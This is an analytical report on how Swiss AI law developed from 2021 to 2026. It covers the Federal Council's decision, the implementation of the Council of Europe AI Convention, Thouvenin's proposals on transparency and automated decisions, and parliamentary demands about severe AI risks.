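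In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, Thouvenin (2026) wrote that the Federal Council had rightly rejected regulating AI as a technology. He had recommended against such regulation since 2021.

### The 2021 proposals beside the decision

In the table, "adopted" means that the Federal Council chose the course proposed in the 2021 position paper, for whatever reason. Most of the specific proposals were still undecided after February 2025, because the Council had set a direction and left the details to the bill.

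| Proposal in 2021 | Status after the decision | What the government decided or considered |
|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws instead of passing a general AI act | Adopted | Sector-specific changes where possible, and no product law modelled on the EU AI Act |
| Combine general and sector-specific rules | Adopted | General rules only in areas central to fundamental rights |
| Choose point by point what to take from EU law | Adopted | Ratification of the AI Convention, with room for sector product rules |
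| Tell people when they are dealing with a machine | Left open | More transparency, with no specific labelling duty yet |
| Make significant automated decisions understandable | Left open | Officials suggested extending the duty to inform people to partly automated decisions |
| Public register of the administration's systems | Left open | Officials included it in the minimal version of ratification |
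| General equal-treatment law binding companies | Left open | Officials mentioned stronger protection against private discrimination only in the ambitious version |
| Easier proof for victims of discrimination | Not taken up | The overview contains no such proposal |
| Treat algorithmic systems as products in liability law | Left open | Officials saw a need to modernize the Product Liability Act but wanted to wait for the EU's revised directive |
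| Examine bans on mass facial recognition and social scoring | Left open | The Federal Council considered it too early to name specific measures |
| Broad commission of experts to work out the details | Not taken up | Federal offices did the work and consulted outsiders |

The Federal Council adopted the paper's general approach, which business representatives also favoured, but had not committed itself to the equal-treatment law, the proposal that would have changed most for a rejected job applicant or borrower. The position paper had relied on that law to make up for the absence of the EU AI Act's detailed duties. If the Federal Council omitted both, it would be following only the more convenient half of the paper's advice.

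### Citations in the federal reports

The AI overview cites no work by the DSI or the ITSL. Its bibliography includes a survey of internet use by Michael Latzer and colleagues at the University of Zurich, but they are communication researchers and the survey makes no proposal for AI law. As an example of public calls for action, the officials cited an appeal by AlgorithmWatch, whose Swiss branch had helped to write the 2021 position paper.

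The AI overview cites two older federal documents for the principle of technology neutrality, a 2018 Federal Council report on blockchain and the 2019 report of the AI working group. The government therefore had its own version of the principle before the TA-SWISS study of 2020 and the researchers' meeting in Balsthal. The government's version allows exceptions where necessary, whereas the position paper proposed general rules without exceptions.

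The FOJ's legal analysis does cite one of the DSI's directors. Its chapter on criminal law refers at least five times to the June 2021 article by Braun Binder, Burri, Thouvenin and three other law professors, on questions such as where a manufacturer's responsibility ends and a user's begins, and when using a risky system counts as negligence. So the FOJ's lawyers had read the article, which also argues against an AI law. But these citations concern criminal liability, and the article came out before the DSI's workshop.

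### Approval from business, impatience on the left

The business federation economiesuisse, which had already opposed EU-style legislation, welcomed the decision on the day it came out. Its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* praised the government for showing little sympathy for adopting the EU AI Act, which the federation considered a source of ideas but a poor template. Economiesuisse wanted a Swiss approach that stayed compatible with the country's main trading partners, and argued that many Swiss laws were already fit for AI. A separate Swiss approach may conflict with that compatibility, since the further Swiss rules move from the EU's, the harder it becomes to have the EU recognize them as equivalent.

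Like economiesuisse, the Alternative Liste (AL), a left-wing party in Zurich, thought the decision went in the right direction, but the party considered it too hesitant and short-sighted. AL Zürich's *Mehr Mut bei der Regulation von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) called for much firmer action because of the power technology companies had accumulated.

The Marti interpellation was more detailed. Its nine questions included why the government put innovation ahead of human rights, why it would not prohibit uses such as social scoring, and why it had made no provision for training data. The Federal Council replied that its goals ranked equally and expressly included fundamental rights. It added that its approach still allowed bans and product rules for particular sectors, and that officials were examining copyright in training data separately.

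Marti had also asked how much legal certainty Swiss companies would have in Europe without the EU's rules. The government answered that companies selling AI products there had to comply with the EU AI Act anyway, and that adopting it in Switzerland would not guarantee easier market access. This was a good answer for exporters but less help to people in Switzerland worried about systems that the EU would ban or strictly regulate, because the Federal Council had so far promised only to consider what was needed for those systems.

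## Turning the AI Convention into Swiss law, 2025 to 2026

After the February 2025 decision, federal officials had to turn the AI Convention, which mostly sets aims, into rules that a bank or a job centre could follow. The convention doesn't apply directly in Switzerland, so people can rely on its guarantees only where Swiss law provides for them. Much of the debate since then has been about how much three of its articles require of private companies.

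Article 8 requires transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Article 15 requires effective safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. Where the context calls for it, people must also be told that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. Article 16 requires a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems throughout their life cycle.

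The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) says the FOJ's draft act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. OFCOM's separate non-binding measures, such as sector dialogues and guidelines, are meant to cover what the act leaves out.

### The workshop of 27 October 2025

More than a year before the planned consultation, the FOJ invited outsiders to spend a day working on the Convention. The preparatory booklet, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2025), covers nine topics: impact assessments, bans, democracy, equality and non-discrimination, automated decisions, technical standards and codes of conduct, supervision, transparency, and innovation and research. Each participant was to discuss two of them in small groups. The booklet does not show whether DSI researchers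 attended, because the FOJ put the group lists on a separate website.

The pages on impact assessments matter most for companies. The Data Protection Act already requires companies and federal bodies to assess data processing in advance if it poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. The FOJ wrote that this is not enough to satisfy the Convention. An AI system can do harm without processing personal data, and the existing assessment doesn't necessarily cover every relevant right, such as protection against discrimination. For instance, a delivery firm's software could exclude immigrant neighbourhoods using only street-level statistics.

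Enforcement is also weak. A company that still sees a high risk after its assessment should normally consult the data protection commissioner, but it can ask its own data protection adviser instead. Private companies very rarely go to the commissioner. The law doesn't directly punish a company for skipping the assessment, but the commissioner can order one and threaten a fine of up to CHF 250,000 if the company doesn't comply.

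To implement Article 16, states can draw on HUDERIA, a non-binding assessment method that the Council of Europe's AI committee developed. The FOJ wanted a method precise enough to prevent harm but not so cumbersome that it would hinder use in practice.

The FOJ considered a statutory ban on certain uses of AI by authorities largely symbolic, because the constitution already forbids authorities to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis and Parliament could repeal the ban at any time. In its view, however, only an explicit rule could stop companies from using, say, emotion recognition or social scoring. The FOJ considered the choice of banned uses mainly a political question.

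The booklet was cautious about the general equal-treatment law that the DSI had proposed in 2021. It acknowledges that some people want such a law and that stronger protection against discrimination would obviously help with AI too, if the political will existed. But it treats the law as separate from its main task of finding targeted changes, such as more transparency and risk analyses that look for discrimination, so supporters can't count on the AI bill to deliver an equal-treatment law.

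The FOJ added that some existing supervisory authorities are not independent enough to satisfy the Convention. Parliament could create a new AI authority or widen the mandate of an existing one, but the government had not yet chosen between these options.

### How much does the Convention require of companies?

Thouvenin gave a detailed answer on 30 March 2026 in *Jusletter*, an online law journal. He starts from the Convention's purpose, which is to make the use of AI compatible with fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. In Switzerland, fundamental rights generally bind the state and not private parties, and only the state is responsible for upholding the rule of law.

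Thouvenin concludes that Switzerland must apply the Convention's requirements to private parties in only two situations. The first is where a fundamental right binds them directly, which is probably true only of equal pay for women and men. The second is where their activity affects how democracy works, which he thinks is probably limited to the media and large communication platforms. On this reading, Switzerland could ratify the treaty without imposing any new duty on a bank that uses AI to refuse loans. He wants Parliament to go beyond this legal minimum where that makes sense.

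The FOJ had also read the treaty narrowly in 2024, but it included cases in which a fundamental right applies to private parties indirectly, through ordinary law. Thouvenin expects Parliament to consider these indirect effects, but he doesn't think they create an obligation to act. The disagreement determines whether the Convention covers discrimination by a private lender, because the right to equal treatment binds private lenders only indirectly.

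The Convention creates no new fundamental rights, as the FOJ's booklet also states, and this supports Thouvenin's position. But Article 3 expressly requires states to address the risks from private companies. The negotiators argued about this provision for a long time, which suggests that it covers more than equal pay, the media and large platforms.

The workshop booklet also fits poorly with his premise. It describes risks from AI in both companies and the administration, and says officials should consider them as a whole instead of relying on separate measures for transparency or data protection. It describes assessing a system before it is used as the core of Article 16. Thouvenin's article doesn't discuss Article 16 and leaves discrimination and supervision to later papers, so his case is incomplete on the subjects where companies would have the most to do.

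In February 2025 the Federal Council emphasized transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. By October 2026 OFCOM's description of the draft act had added risk assessment to these topics. This suggests that officials were taking Article 16 seriously, though the draft could still require risk assessments only from authorities and a few companies.

### What Thouvenin would change

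Thouvenin makes five proposals. Most would go into either the Data Protection Act or the platform bill, a draft federal act on communication platforms and search engines that the Federal Council published on 29 October 2025.

Thouvenin wants large platforms and search engines to explain why users see particular content. Data protection law lets users find out which personal data a platform holds about them, but not how its recommender system ranks posts. The platform bill would require companies to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and how much each one counts. Thouvenin thinks this provision would meet the Convention's requirement, and he approves of it covering every recommender system, whether or not it uses AI.

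He reports that the FOJ, in its legal analysis, thought a general duty to label AI-generated content could make sense, including for private parties. He doubts this because people no longer assume that a human made what they see, and because people and machines now produce most content together. It would be hard to tell when a text that an author wrote and a chatbot polished needs a label.

He also argues that deception, not AI as such, endangers democracy. A video in which a politician appears to say something she never said is misleading even if a film editor made it by hand. He would therefore require large platforms to label inauthentic content, but only if it is politically or socially relevant. Platforms would pass this duty on to users through their terms of use and check reported posts, without having to monitor everything. He sees no need for a similar law for news media, because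 the Swiss Press Council has called for labels on AI content since January 2024 and the major media appear to comply.

His point about mixed authorship is strong. His argument from habit is weaker, because expecting fakes in general doesn't help a viewer recognize a particular one. Under his alternative, platforms would also have to judge whether a post is genuine. He accepts that they would label doubtful cases because he considers a label a mild measure, but a candidate whose genuine video was labeled in the week before an election would not consider it mild.

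On 6 May 2025, the National Council rejected a motion by Raphaël Mahaim of the Greens calling for rules on deepfakes, according to datenrecht.ch. When members discussed mandatory labels, the Federal Council pointed to the coming AI bill.

Thouvenin is more willing to regulate conversations with machines. He thinks Article 15 would rarely oblige Switzerland to regulate them between private parties, but he sees hardly any reason not to. In his view, people should always be able to recognize that they are dealing with a machine. If this is obvious, as with many customer-service chatbots, the company doesn't have to do anything. Otherwise it should design the system to make this clear, and tell people explicitly only if design isn't enough. He would put the rule in the Data Protection Act, as the DSI proposed in 2021, even though the rule would also cover a robot waiter that processes no personal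 data. He admits that this is untidy but knows of no better place.

Thouvenin's proposal on AI training would mainly benefit developers. Swiss law lets a company depart from the normal data protection principles if its interest in doing so outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The Data Protection Act lists examples of such an overriding interest, which resembles the "legitimate interest" in EU law. Thouvenin would add the training, validation and testing of AI models to the list, provided the developer takes sufficient measures to stop others from extracting personal data from the finished model. He believes courts should already reach this result under the existing example for research, planning and statistics, but he wants certainty.

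He argues in part that training has no consequences for the people whose data a developer uses. This is hard to reconcile with his own condition, which exists because a trained model can reveal personal data.

### A clerk who signs off a machine's refusal

The remaining proposal concerns decisions that a machine effectively makes and a human confirms. The Data Protection Act gives people special rights only when a decision is based exclusively on automated processing. Thouvenin writes that these rights have had little practical effect, because few companies fully automate important decisions. Most use software to support an employee. But employees tend to follow a machine's recommendation even when they would have spotted the mistake on their own. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it gets worse under time pressure or when people have to justify disagreeing with the machine.

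Suppose the bank whose software turned down the loan applicant within seconds now adds a clerk. The software scores her application and recommends refusal. The clerk has forty cases to finish before lunch and would have to justify in writing any decision to overrule the software, so he clicks "confirm".

Because a human took part, the bank doesn't have to tell the applicant that a machine effectively made the decision, explain its logic or have somebody look at her case properly.

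Many lawyers and some politicians want to extend these rights to "partly automated" decisions. This would help her, but it would also cover a refusal by a clerk who spent an hour on her payslips and treated the score as one factor among many. Thouvenin thinks this goes too far because software already plays some part in most company decisions. He would replace "exclusively" with "substantially" (*im Wesentlichen*). The law would then cover the refusal that the clerk merely confirmed, but not one based mainly on the clerk's own work.

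Thouvenin considers it acceptable for the bank to mention such decisions in its general privacy policy, as companies mostly do now. The applicant would still have to ask whether software had substantially decided her case, and the bank would have to tell her and disclose the data and logic it used. She could state her position and demand a human review only after making this request. People can now demand a review of a fully automated decision without asking for this information first, so his proposal would extend the right to more people but make it harder to use.

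He acknowledges most people don't read privacy policies. He suspects few want to know how a company reached its decision, but says no empirical studies settle the matter.

"Substantially" would also be hard for an applicant to prove, because the applicant doesn't know how long the bank's clerks spend on each case or how often they overrule the software. A duty to record these figures would help, but Thouvenin doesn't propose one.

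The Bundesamt für Justiz had gone further in its workshop booklet, writing that legislation appeared necessary to cover partly automated decisions. Its example of a gap in the law was a score that later feeds into a decision. Thouvenin's rule would not cover a score that a clerk weighs against other evidence.

### The DSI's response to the platform bill

Thouvenin was also one of nine researchers who wrote the DSI's consultation response on the platform bill, *Vernehmlassungsantwort Bundesgesetz über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen*. In it, Bernstein, Gilardi and colleagues explain that the DSI's Strategy Lab had already discussed several of the bill's subjects in 2024. On 14 January 2026 the ITSL organized a workshop and a public event with representatives of business, the administration and civil society. The nine researchers, who came from computer science, political science,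 law, ethics and communication studies, then wrote the response, and Volz did the final editing.

The bill would apply only to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the Swiss population use. The researchers want to keep this threshold only for the most demanding duties, because a platform can be very influential among teenagers or in one language region without reaching it. Under their proposal, all platforms would have to offer a procedure for reporting any unlawful content, not just hate speech, and medium-sized ones would also need a complaints procedure. In return, platforms would be liable for users' unlawful content only if they know of it and fail to act promptly, as in the EU.

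The researchers also want large platforms to reduce the risks they identify. The bill would only require platforms to assess risks, which the researchers consider pointless on its own. Anyone drafting rules under Article 16 faces the same objection, since a bank could describe its software's bias in an impact assessment and keep using the software.

The researchers also want platforms to check users' ages before showing content unsuitable for minors, but they oppose a general ban on social media for young people. They call for better access to platform data and a legal framework for joint experiments with the companies. As researchers, they would benefit from this themselves, though outside checks on platforms do depend on such data.

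Many of these demands follow the EU's Digital Services Act. The DSI researchers who advised against copying the EU AI Act thus wanted Swiss platform law to move closer to EU law. This is consistent with their 2021 advice to decide point by point.

Citing the AI Convention, Bernstein and colleagues ask for labels on bots on platforms of every size, but not for Thouvenin's label on inauthentic political content. They support the duty to explain recommender systems but expect it to have little practical effect for now, because even the companies only partly understand how their machine-learning systems weigh so many pieces of data. Thouvenin also signed this assessment. So even if the provision satisfies Article 8, as he argues in *Jusletter*, users may learn very little from it.

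### The interim results of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of two results of its work on non-binding measures. One is a report on current and planned AI measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and media, based on a survey of all federal agencies. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write a voluntary AI code. According to the Federal Office of Communications, the guide offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for agreeing on a code.

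The guide could be useful to a small trade association without a legal department. But it creates no rights for customers or job applicants, and the FOJ had already doubted that self-regulation would satisfy the Convention.

The binding rules will take longer. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) confirms that the delayed consultation is planned for spring 2027, so it may overlap with the international AI summit that Switzerland is hosting in Geneva in June 2027.

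### Parliament's demands on severe AI risks

The summit has drawn the attention of members of Parliament to the dangers of the most capable AI models, a subject the Convention barely covers. In July 2026 Switzerland supported international regulation but wanted to keep it as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that by early October, National Council members from all parliamentary groups were calling for the summit to centre on global AI risks. They wanted Switzerland to take the lead on minimum standards for the most capable models.

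Days later, about 30 of Parliament's 246 members founded a group on AI, led by Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party. The group wants to learn about AI from specialists in research, business and society before Parliament decides on rules. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) lists the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, as supporters. Researchers could use the group's events to reach legislators, but Salesforce, which has a commercial interest in the rules, is already helping to run the group.

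The most far-reaching demand came from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories. Their motion would instruct the Federal Council to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from particularly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council opposes the motion but shares part of its aim. Parliament can still adopt the motion.

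Twelve days later Gerhard Andrey, another National Council member, argued in *Parldigi direkt* that the summit must produce more than a group photo (Andrey, 2026). *Parldigi direkt* is the column of Parldigi, the parliamentary group with which the DSI runs its courses for legislators. Andrey was giving his own view, not the DSI's.

In their main texts on AI law, the DSI researchers take no position on such an agreement. The 2021 position paper predates the current models, and neither Thouvenin's article nor the response to the platform bill covers severe risks. The agreement would also fit poorly with the researchers' preference for technology-neutral rules, because it would have to single out certain AI models before anyone could identify a specific harm. But amending Swiss laws on lending or employment would do little to control a dangerous model that a company develops abroad.
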